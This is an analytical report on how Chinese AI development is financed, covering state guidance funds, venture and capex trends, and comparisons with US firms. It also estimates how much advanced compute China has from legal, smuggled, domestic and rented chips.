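The best-known figure for Chinese guidance funds is 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) through the end of 2024. Wang traces it to the research firm Zero2IPO, which added up the registered capital of 2,178 funds. Registered capital is money that investors have committed but may not have paid in. The total also includes funds for public-private infrastructure projects, which have little to do with technology. Without those, 2,023 funds had commitments of 6.44 trillion yuan, or 62 percent of their 10.39 trillion yuan target.

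New funds have the same gap between target and cash. *一周产业基金｜银行系AIC加码早期投资；沈阳发布10亿元AI基金* (姚, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's round-up of one week's new funds, describes a Shenzhen fund for AI, robotics and other hardware (the 10-year fund in the table) with a target of 2 billion yuan and a first instalment of 600 million. Some funds in the round-up have very local purposes. One in Hunan province, with a target of 1 billion yuan and 789 million so far, invests in smart weighing and measuring instruments and supports an industrial park for them in Hengyang.

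A layered system also makes double counting easy. If a national fund puts a billion yuan into a regional fund, which passes it to a sub-fund, all three can count it in their announced sizes.

The national funds closest to AI are smaller:

| Fund | Launch | Announced size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund ("Big Fund"), phase one | 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan | chipmaking, equipment and materials |
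| Big Fund, phase two | 2019 | 204 billion yuan | the same |
| Big Fund, phase three | 2024 | 344 billion yuan | the same, with more for AI chips |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | January 2025 | 60 billion yuan | early-stage firms, from computing and data to robots and vehicles |
| National venture capital guidance fund | 2025 | 100 billion yuan | start-ups in AI, chips, quantum technology, biotechnology and other fields |

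The three phases of the Big Fund total about 687 billion yuan, more than eleven times the size of the national AI fund. Part of the AI fund's money is not new, because the government took it from the Big Fund's third phase.

Even the AI fund isn't mainly for frontier models. *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (Yicai, 2026) lists the robot makers Galbot and Deep Robotics among the fund's investments. State-owned companies outside the guidance-fund system are also moving into chips. The insurer China Life is setting up a $737 million semiconductor fund, according to *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* (Feng, 2026).

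Banks lend much larger sums. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* puts loans to small and medium-sized technology companies at 3.27 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, up 21 percent in a year. That total covers every kind of technology. Banks also want regular repayments, which a lab with heavy losses can't promise. Rhodium Group found that Chinese banks were concentrating their lending on the largest borrowers, often state-owned companies.

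### State investors fill the gap that foreigners left

Foreign investors paid for much of China's first internet boom. According to Wang, deals that included a foreign investor fell from 54.8 percent of Chinese venture investment by value in 2018 to about 20 percent in 2023. Funds that raise money in dollars fell from nearly 14 percent of venture fundraising in 2021 to about 1 percent in early 2025. Political tension between China and the United States drove most of this, and American rules on outbound investment sped it up. Tng and George, who count only AI deals, find a much lower foreign share, which fell from a peak of 9 or 10 percent to 3.7 percent in 2023, then rose to 7.1 percent in 2025.

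Private Chinese investors did not replace foreign investors. In 2018, new rules on asset management cut off the wealth-management products that had been the largest domestic source of private money. The Chinese government then cracked down on Alibaba and other technology companies, and American auditing rules made New York listings risky. Private-equity and venture investment in all sectors fell from 1.4 trillion yuan in 2021 to 700 billion in 2023, according to Rhodium Group.

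State investors partly filled the gap. Government-led funds contributed 41 percent of the money that limited partners put into Chinese funds in 2023, up from 30 percent in 2020. With state-owned companies included, the 2023 figure was 78 percent. Wang puts the state's share of new contributions at 82 percent in 2024. That figure covers venture funds in every sector and leaves out what Alibaba or ByteDance spends from its own profits, so it isn't the state's share of all Chinese AI funding. It does mean that a start-up looking for venture money in 2024 would mostly have met investors with state money behind them.

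AI investment fell in the general collapse and then stabilised. Tng and George count $23.3 billion of venture investment in Chinese AI companies in 2021, $7.8 billion in 2023 and $10.5 billion in 2025. Early-stage investment fell hardest, from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025, so starting a new lab today would be harder than expanding an existing one. Government-linked investors joined more than 140 AI deals in 2025, compared with fewer than ten a year before 2018.

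Fundraising has gone much better for the leading labs this year. In January, Zhipu, MiniMax and two chip designers listed in Hong Kong within eight days and raised $2.4 billion in total, including $559 million for Zhipu and $619 million for MiniMax. According to a May cover story in Caixin Global (2026), Moonshot finished one round at a valuation of $8 billion and immediately opened another, eventually at $18 billion. StepFun, another model developer, expected to raise nearly $2.5 billion before a Hong Kong listing, and DeepSeek was also in talks with investors.

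MiniMax and Zhipu also traded at more than 100 times their annualised revenue, compared with 20 to 30 times for Anthropic, according to Caixin Global. By the price test, that suggests capital is cheap for the few labs that can list. At Zhipu's July market value of $65 billion, new shares worth 5 percent of the company would raise about $3.3 billion, nearly six times what it raised in January, if investors would buy them near that price. Share prices this high can also fall, which is a risk for a lab that plans its next training run around them.

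Foreign money may be returning through partnerships with local government funds. Yicai's *VC Firms, Local Government Funds Ally to Back Chinese Tech Startups* reported in November that multinational investors were moving to these partnerships from offshore dollar funds. If this continues, foreign investors will add money to the state-led system but won't offer start-ups much of an alternative to it.

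### The American comparison

China's AI start-ups received barely a tenth of the more than $380 billion that went to American ones between 2023 and 2026, according to Boston Consulting Group figures cited by Yap (2026) in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models*. Yap runs the Asian arm of a financing company and so has an interest in concluding that Chinese start-ups need new sources of finance. But the ratio is believable, because PitchBook's yearly totals for China from 2023 to April 2026 add up to about $38 billion, almost exactly a tenth of $380 billion.

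Chinese model developers received only part of that. Of the ten largest rounds on PitchBook's list since 2023, the largest went to Rokid, which makes augmented-reality devices, and the second largest to Avatr, which makes electric cars. PitchBook counts both as AI companies.

The large companies' spending shows a smaller gap. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026, surveys 13 companies that the study describes as listed:

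- the internet and cloud groups Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu
- the equipment maker Huawei (actually unlisted) and the three state-owned telecom operators
- the AI labs Zhipu and MiniMax
- four independent data-centre companies

Rhodium Group expects Chinese capex on AI to rise 103 percent in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), and to pass 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. It estimates American data-centre investment at around $800 billion this year and China's AI build-out at 15 to 20 percent of America's. The Chinese forecast is based on companies' spending plans. It seems to include ByteDance, which is not among the 13 companies, since Rhodium Group names ByteDance's bigger budget as the largest source of this year's increase.

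The gap may have narrowed, but the evidence is weak. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, cites a Rhodium Group estimate that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese ones in 2025. A rise in Chinese spending to 15 or 20 percent of the American level in one year would be large. If Chinese spending doubled in 2026, that rise would also mean American spending grew by only about 17 percent, which is hard to believe during the largest data-centre boom so far. The two estimates probably cover different things.

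Free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capex, has fallen sharply in both countries.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu | Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle |
| Free cash flow, 2025 | 170 billion yuan | $191 billion |
| Free cash flow, first half of 2026 | −16 billion yuan | $14 billion |
| Main outside finance | share sales and bank loans | long-term bonds |

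The five American companies replaced the lost cash with debt, raising a net $163 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025. Chinese companies have not yet issued bonds on anything like that scale, so Rhodium Group thinks their expansion depends on the stock market staying strong. It also points out that profits from shopping and advertising, which used to pay for everything else, depend on Chinese households, whose spending growth is slowing.

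The investment bank UBS and the credit-rating agency Moody's are less concerned. According to Yicai's *China's Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely*, UBS analysts calculated that capex took 10 percent of revenue and 50 percent of operating cash flow at big Chinese cloud companies, compared with 27 and 71 percent at their American rivals. They added that parent companies fund the leading Chinese models with their own cash. Moody's sees large cash reserves and restrained borrowing at the Chinese cloud companies, according to a September report in Caixin Global (2026).

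These views conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different periods and measure different things. UBS used third-quarter results from 2025, before this year's jump in spending. By the first half of 2026, capex at Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had reached 208 billion yuan, slightly more than the cash their businesses generated. Moody's looks at accumulated savings, while Rhodium Group looks at yearly cash flow. A company with large savings can run a negative cash flow for some time, and it could also start issuing bonds, as Moody's expects some to do.

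Tencent's AI prepayments also distort the Chinese cash figures. The company paid about 51 billion yuan in advance for AI in the second quarter, nearly as much as its 59 billion yuan of capex. Without those prepayments, the three companies' free cash flow would have been positive, at about 35 billion yuan. But the prepayments also went to AI, so capex alone understates Tencent's AI spending.

Capex is also an imperfect measure of how much money a company has, because a company that can't get chips doesn't spend the money. Tencent's capex fell gradually during 2025, which Rhodium Group attributes to difficulty obtaining chips.

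Rhodium Group expects that even a more aggressive state push would stay focused on chips rather than shift to frontier labs. The size of the Big Fund and the recent choices of state investors support this. If the national AI fund spent its 60 billion yuan evenly over five years, the 12 billion a year would be a little over 1 percent of this year's planned capex. State investment could still help the labs a great deal if it produced better domestic chips, but that would be slower and less certain than giving them money.

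### Do good companies want state money?

Whether state money helps depends partly on who accepts it. *Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2023) reports a late-2019 experiment on this question with 688 Chinese fund managers, who together managed nearly $1 trillion. Each manager rated 20 invented profiles of possible investors (limited partners) on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly varied the profiles' details, including government ties, to separate the effect of those ties from that of other traits, such as the investor's size. The managers had a reason to answer honestly because Zero2IPO, which helped run the survey, promised to use their ratings to introduce them to suitable real investors.

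On average, government ties lowered an investor's rating by 0.114 points, which is small given that the ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points. The effect looks larger in money terms, because having already placed at least 1 billion yuan raised an investor's rating by only 0.147 points. From that comparison, Colonnelli and colleagues calculate that the average manager would give up nearly $70 million of investment to avoid government ties.

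Responses varied with the manager's ownership and the level of government. Managers with some state ownership didn't mind government ties, while private managers marked them down by 0.173 points. Ties to the central government lowered ratings by 0.327 points. Ties to local governments did not measurably lower them, perhaps because a local government can speed up permits and offer tax breaks. Private managers with the best results disliked government money most. In a 2021 follow-up survey of 361 of the managers, respondents named interference in investment decisions as the main drawback.

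State investors are often criticised for favouring mediocre managers. They put disproportionate sums into funds that the state partly owned, which had a median return of 23 percent a year, compared with 31 percent for private funds. Corruption or bad judgement could explain this pattern, but so could private managers' reluctance, if the best of them turned state investors away.

In 2019 fund managers could still refuse such partners. By 2024, when state investors supplied 82 percent of new money, many managers probably had to accept partners they would once have refused. The experiment also surveyed fund managers, who invest in start-ups, so it provides no direct evidence about AI labs. It shows that state money had drawbacks for the people who used it, so a yuan from the state may be worth less to a good company than a yuan from a private investor.

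### Does state money pick good companies?

Government funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to Beraja and colleagues. They combined two investment databases with China's company register, and used keywords such as "machine learning" and "robotics" to identify the 1.4 million AI companies from which the 9,623 are drawn.

Government funds chose companies that looked weaker. At the time of investment, these companies had produced about a third as much AI software as privately backed ones. But they then grew faster, and their software output rose by about 500 percent by the end of 2023. In the 4,115 cases where a company received both kinds of money, government money usually came first, as it did for about 71 percent of the companies founded after 2010. Private investors were most likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company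 directly rather than investing through another fund, and this effect was strongest for companies that had produced little software.

Beraja and colleagues interpret this as evidence that government funds have useful information. A local official may know which founders are capable, or which companies fit a policy the government hasn't announced yet. They also find that government funds are spread more widely across the country, while private funds cluster in rich coastal cities, so government funds may reach good companies that private investors never meet.

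The growth figure makes the weaker group look better, though, because that group started with less output. A company that goes from one software product to six has grown by 500 percent, while a company that starts with three reaches six by doubling its output. Companies with private backing still finished ahead in total output. Beraja and colleagues also raise the possibility that private investors followed the government because they wanted its connections, and the study can't rule this out. They say it remains open whether the returns justified the spending.

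For frontier AI, the average size of the investments may matter more than how well they are chosen. Dividing $184 billion among 9,623 companies gives each about $19 million. That can pay for a useful start-up, but Zhipu's listing alone raised about 29 times as much, and Zhipu is still short of what its American rivals spend. Dividing money among thousands of companies and every province is a reasonable way to spread AI through an economy, but it is poorly suited to funding one very large training run.

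### A hundred models and many idle data centres

The best-known case of duplication is the "Hundred Model War". After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese companies rushed to build their own language models, and by mid-2023 China had at least 130, about 40 percent of the world's total. Wang describes many of them as nearly identical. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the episode "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power." Li had an interest in saying so, since Baidu was competing with most of those companies, but the complaint is plausible. When chips are scarce, training many similar models leaves fewer chips for the best lab.

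Local governments made the same mistake with data centres. The national "Eastern Data, Western Computing" plan aimed to move heavy computing to western provinces with cheap power, but many local governments elsewhere wanted data centres too. By June 2024 China had built or was building more than 250, and *Tech war* (Pan, 2024) was already reporting warnings of a glut. TechRadar counts more than 500 projects announced in 2023 and 2024, with at least 150 finished by the end of 2024, and cites Chinese press reports that up to 80 percent of the new capacity stood idle.

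Nobody seems to have measured the idle share nationally. Wang reports that many facilities have stood empty or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, which fits the 80 percent figure but may come from the same press reports. Cancellations also suggest overbuilding, with Tom's Hardware reporting more than 100 scrapped projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. The planning agency has since banned small computing facilities that local authorities pay for, and it wants new projects to show purchase contracts and a minimum level of use. Many data centres were still idle in May 2026, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, which blamed rivalry between local governments.

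China may be short of compute even though it has idle data centres. Some of these centres are too far from users to respond quickly, and many have mixed or unsuitable chips that operators can't easily combine into one large system. When a city buys a few hundred chips to meet a target, it spends money on compute that a frontier lab can't use.

### The case that waste builds an industry

Wang argues that a successful industrial policy can produce this waste, and electric cars are the best evidence. About 500 Chinese electric-car ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019, helped by subsidies and tax breaks. Around 400 of them closed when the government began to withdraw the subsidies and competition increased. Their investors lost a lot of money, but the surviving companies had learned to make cars very cheaply, and in 2025 one of them, BYD, overtook Tesla as the world's largest seller of battery-electric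 cars.

AI shows some of the same signs. The price war among Chinese model developers cut the cost of using their models by more than 90 percent. In the first half of 2025, China's public clouds processed 536.7 trillion tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, nearly five times as many as in all of 2024. Chinese developers then found customers abroad. Roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered in two years, but on Wang's view this is how the system selects winners.

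This argument is strong for the spread of AI, which needs low prices and many competing suppliers, but weaker for frontier models. A car factory can make competitive cars for years after its first investors have lost their money, so the next owner gets a valuable asset cheaply. A frontier model loses much of its value when a better one appears a few months later, and the lab must then pay for another. Competition among many firms can identify the best engineers and teach them to keep costs down, and China's price war probably did some of that. But each surviving firm still needs enough money, year after year, to train its next model. The state's funds are not designed to provide it, so the leading labs have to get it from parent companies, private investors and the stock market.

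## Compute: how many advanced chips Chinese developers can use

Developers in China use chips bought legally from American companies, chips smuggled into the country, chips designed by Huawei and other Chinese companies, and chips rented in data centres abroad. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates the total from all four sources through 2025 at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

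| Channel | H100-equivalents | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | sales estimates from company filings |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 | court cases and press investigations |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | shipments reported by the makers |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | known projects, plus an allowance for unknown ones |

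The conversion divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. The estimate for legal purchases is the best documented, while the estimate for rented chips is the largest and least certain.

### Legal purchases and the American controls

American rules have decided which chips Nvidia could sell in China, and Nvidia has redesigned its products after each change.

- October 2022: the Commerce Department restricted AI chips according to their arithmetic speed and the speed of the links between them. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, which were about as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower links.
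- October 2023: the department tightened the limits to cover both. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had about 15 percent of the arithmetic speed of its best chip of the time but plenty of memory bandwidth.
- December 2024: new controls covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that AI chips need.
- April 2025: the department required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales.
- July 2025: Washington changed course and Nvidia announced that it would get licences. Beijing then restricted H20 imports, and sales did not resume.
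- First half of 2026: Washington loosened the rules on paper and Nvidia prepared to export the stronger H200, but in the spring ChinaTalk found the orders still in regulatory limbo. In Congress, the proposed SCALE Act would have allowed exports only up to 110 percent of the performance of the best chips China can make at scale.

Allowing Chinese companies to buy the A800 and H800 was a serious mistake in American policy. They had about a year to buy the H800 and acquired roughly 116,000, each as fast as an H100 at arithmetic. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. Chinese companies later bought about 1.5 million H20s, which add up to only 224,000 H100-equivalents.

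Since mid-2025 the shortage of legal Nvidia chips has been partly Beijing's choice. The government wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and it has accepted that this sets the labs back somewhat.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's and would make smuggled chips about a third of the compute physically in China.

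Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. The largest case concerns employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom American prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers. Epoch AI discounts the allegations that may be false, then scales up the rest to account for undetected smuggling. Its middle assumption, that about a quarter of diverted chips have been detected, gives a total of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second method multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by how much each one sells, which gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

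Both methods depend on guesses about unobserved quantities. ChinaTalk's middle estimate for 2025 rose 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents, when a single indictment in the Supermicro case became public.

Customs data support the view that smuggling is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the ratio of dollars to computing power in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents. This estimate covers only one route and may include chips from the known cases.

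Smuggled chips may also be less useful than the same number of legally bought ones. Nvidia would not service a large cluster of them, and outsiders don't know how well Chinese engineers can repair them.

### Chinese chips and repurposed graphics cards

Huawei's 1.25 million Ascend chips supply about 700,000 H100-equivalents, more than three-quarters of the Chinese total. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head follows with 70,500, then Cambricon with 44,000, Hygon with 26,600 and Baidu's Kunlunxin with 25,800. Several smaller firms make up the rest.

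Those ratings come from the manufacturers, and real performance may be lower. ChinaTalk counts each Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, as 0.77 of an H100. DeepSeek's tests found that it reached about 60 percent of an H100's performance, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Using DeepSeek's figure would lower the Chinese total by about 110,000 H100 equivalents.

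Chinese chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share of the country's market for data-centre AI chips fell to 34 percent and Huawei's rose to 28 percent, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, down 44 percent from a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000, up from a little over 300,000, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026).

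IDC does not specify which Nvidia products it counted, but many may be workstation cards, since Nvidia could sell few of its data-centre chips in China by then. A Financial Times investigation found that Chinese technology companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards for AI in a single year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*. The buyers included Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and they chose models such as the RTX Pro 6000D and RTX Pro 5000, according to China Money Network. They have also reportedly ordered more than two million of a successor, the RTX Pro 5500, for delivery after 2026.

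Nobody seems to have published an H100-equivalent figure for these cards. If each is worth between one and two H20s, a million of them add about 150,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents. They use ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM and suit simpler work, so they probably help more by freeing better chips for training than by training large models themselves.

### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can rent chips in Malaysia without importing them, and export controls barely restricted this until a November 2026 American rule on remote access. ChinaTalk starts its estimate with known projects. The largest is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses and the American company Oracle supplies. ChinaTalk then adds Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia and smaller ones elsewhere, and multiplies the total to allow for unreported deals.

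The true figure could be far from a million. The blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound is a limit on what American cloud providers could have had to spare, and nothing suggests that Chinese customers rent nearly that much. Cloud providers know who their customers are but don't publish that information.

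Tencent has agreed to lease 100,000 Nvidia chips from Oracle in Southeast Asia, according to China Money Network. If they are Blackwell chips, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s or more, this one lease would provide at least 250,000 H100-equivalents, more computing power than all the H20s Nvidia sold in China.

Analysts disagree about whether Chinese labs can train large models on chips rented abroad. ChinaTalk thinks they mostly can't, because data takes too long to travel between China and the foreign data centre. But the heavy traffic in a training run flows between chips in the same building, and a delay of a fraction of a second in sending them instructions matters little. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews at a Shanghai conference in July in which Chinese practitioners said that frontier training still relies largely on Blackwell-class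 chips in offshore data centres. These interviews are much better evidence than a theoretical objection. If the practitioners are right, rented offshore chips are both the least certain part of the count and the most important for frontier models.

### The total against American firms

A second ChinaTalk article checks the total by estimating how much compute China's AI services need:

1. Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and other services keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents working at any moment.
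2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55 percent of the time, so this takes 431,000 chips.
3. Training takes another 128,000, which makes nearly 560,000.
4. At any moment only about 20 percent of all the AI chips that China has bought are working, because many are in transit, in reserve or between jobs. Dividing by 20 percent gives 2.8 million.

The two articles agree almost exactly, but their agreement is weak confirmation. The 20 percent figure is a guess from a range of 10 to 30 percent, which would give totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. The calculation also seems to count idle time twice, since the 560,000 already includes idle chips. Dividing only the compute in use by 20 percent gives about 1.4 million. The supply-side count is therefore the better guide, though it is also uncertain.

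At 2.8 million H100-equivalents, China would have had about 14 percent of the world total of roughly 20 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5 percent, but that figure leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from smaller Chinese chipmakers. According to Epoch AI, Google alone owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, and the five largest American cloud and internet companies held 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

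Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 386,000 a year earlier and 103,000 the year before that. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. This is roughly right if the Chinese figure excludes rented chips, which lowers it to 1.8 million. Dozens of Chinese developers share that national stock with recommendation systems and surveillance cameras.

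The gap is probably growing this year. In a comparison of the two companies, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the world's stock at the end of 2025, and Huawei to produce 880,000. Huawei's output and the workstation cards would bring China's total to about 4 million, under a tenth of the new world total, unless Chinese companies also rent or smuggle many more chips.

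American licensing decisions can quickly change how many advanced chips Chinese developers can use. IFP, an American think tank, forecast that the United States would add 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if Washington banned all chip exports and nobody smuggled any. If Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a Blackwell chip with reduced specifications, the ratio would fall to less than four.

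### Why China cannot make enough chips

China more than doubled its output of AI chips this year but still can't meet demand. China Money Network puts supply in 2026 at 3.5 million chips, a million of them made abroad, and demand at more than five million.

Lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon wafers, limits how good each chip can be. The finest circuits need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch company ASML makes almost all of these machines, and export controls keep them out of China, so SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to print fine layers in several passes with older machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the process that Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chip. Contacts told Graylin that a usable Chinese extreme ultraviolet machine was about five years away.

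Multiple passes also lower the yield, the share of chips that work. Blablová and Rahman report yields of 90 percent at TSMC and below 50 percent at SMIC for chips with similarly fine features. Large chips have the lowest yields because each is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, the yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit area and A is the area of the chip. If half of all 665 mm² pieces work, then 66 percent of 400 mm² pieces will. This is probably why Huawei made its newest chip, the Ascend 950, from two pieces of about 400 mm², while the 910C used two of about 665 mm². Huawei got more working chips per wafer but gave up some speed in each. The Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

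Memory limits how many chips Huawei can finish. HBM is a stack of memory dies that sits right beside the processor and feeds it data, and leading AI chips spend much of their time waiting if it is slow. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks before the December 2024 controls, enough for one to two million Ascends, and Epoch AI expects them to run out this year. China's own producer, CXMT, has only begun to make HBM in volume. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei to rely on a mixture of sources in 2026:

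| Chip | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled foreign HBM |

Only about one chip in six will use Chinese HBM. Based on IDC's first-half figure, Huawei would have to ship more than 900,000 chips in the second half to reach the forecast of 1.5 million, so the forecast may be a little high.

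Epoch AI also calculates how much compute Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so it produces nearly 200 times as much compute. By 2028 the HBM gap should shrink to 11 times as CXMT expands, but Nvidia should then have 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte, leaving a total gap of about 100 times. More memory would help Huawei much more now than later, when its weaker processors would become the tighter limit. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as China could supply it in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

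Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them. Nvidia connects 72 chips in a rack, and any of them can exchange data with the others at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix connects 384 chips at a bit less than half the speed per chip, and its new Atlas 950 system is designed for 8,192. At that size Huawei can't give every pair of chips a fast connection, so performance depends on where in the system each part of the model runs. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best with large systems, but Huawei does not publish the measurements that would show how well they work.

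Software is the other weakness. Nvidia has been improving CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips, since 2007. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is more than a decade younger, and developers complain of bugs, crashes and poor documentation. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. CANN could improve quickly if many Chinese labs had to use it, since they would find and report its faults, but the labs still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

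Few analysts think electricity holds China back. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that China can connect four or ten times as many weak chips because "energy's free" there, though he has a commercial interest in concluding that export controls achieve little. Cheap power makes Huawei's approach more affordable, since large systems of weak chips use more electricity, but it does not increase the supply of memory.

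### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* answers Huang by comparing two imaginary countries that each own 2 million H100-equivalents, only one of which can train the next frontier model. That country has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest, in a handful of data centres. The other has about 7 million chips, nearly all weak or old, and its few good ones are spread across several clusters.

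Memory explains much of the difference. A model with 2 trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. A B300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so seven of them could hold the model and a rack of 72 could hold ten copies. An H100 has 80 gigabytes and usually sits in a server of eight, with 640 gigabytes in total, so the same model needs at least four servers. Training takes several times more memory than storing the model, because the chips must also hold intermediate results and the pending changes to each parameter.

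Training and running a model slows down when it doesn't fit in one group of closely linked chips. In a Blackwell rack, each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others but only about 100 to chips outside the rack, so processors wait for data and each added chip helps less. A lab can still train and serve a larger model, but not at a reasonable cost. Huawei's large systems are therefore a sensible response. A CloudMatrix has about 49,000 gigabytes of memory in one linked group, more than twice as much as a Blackwell rack, though it needs 384 chips.

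The unit also doesn't account for differences in numerical precision. Labs increasingly train in 4-bit numbers, which Blackwell chips process about twice as fast as 8-bit ones, while the H100 is no faster with them. Counting in 8-bit speed therefore understates the performance of the newest chips, most of which belong to American companies.

Counting in H100-equivalents can also understate a chip's usefulness. The H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100 but may serve users better than an H100 does, because memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed for much of that work. China's 1.5 million H20s therefore provide much more capacity for serving users than the total suggests. The Ascend 950PR, which makes up half of Huawei's output this year, has slow memory and is specialised for processing the user's prompt before the model starts to answer. It adds a lot to the H100-equivalent count but probably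 very little to China's capacity to train a frontier model.

### What labs use their chips for

DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3 used 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours. All the H800s that Nvidia sold in China could have provided that much computing time in a day. But Epoch AI found that most of a lab's compute spending goes to experiments, not final runs.

Serving users also takes compute that could go to research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025, after research took the larger share in 2024. Half of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would be about 850,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's demand-side article estimates that all of China dedicates 128,000 chips to training, less than a sixth as many. That is probably too low, because it assumes that training clusters run for only four months a year and adds only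 50 million chip-hours nationwide for separate research, about 18 times DeepSeek's final V3 run. But even with three times as many chips, all Chinese developers together would have less than half of what OpenAI uses for research.

Spending by individual labs also shows a US lead. Anthropic spends more than ten times as much as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spends even more. The comparison leaves out Alibaba and ByteDance, which have far more chips than the start-ups, so it fairly represents China's independent labs but overstates the gap for the country as a whole.

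Epoch AI guesses that the compute gap between American and Chinese labs has changed little over the past few years, which would help explain why the capability gap hasn't changed much either. It expects the next two or three years to be harder for China, because American companies are building data centres with millions of chips each. It estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2025, while the world's total stock of compute tripled.

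### What the labs say, and whom they hire

Chinese labs tell visitors that they need more Nvidia chips. Nathan Lambert visited most of the leading labs in spring 2026 and describes a "desperation" for the chips in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*. Everyone regarded Nvidia as the standard for training and felt limited by not having more. They spoke well of Huawei and other Chinese chips for serving, and many labs had access to some. Understanding AI's writer reached the same conclusion after touring Chinese AI companies. Both writers visited Moonshot and may have travelled in the same group, so their accounts may not be independent.

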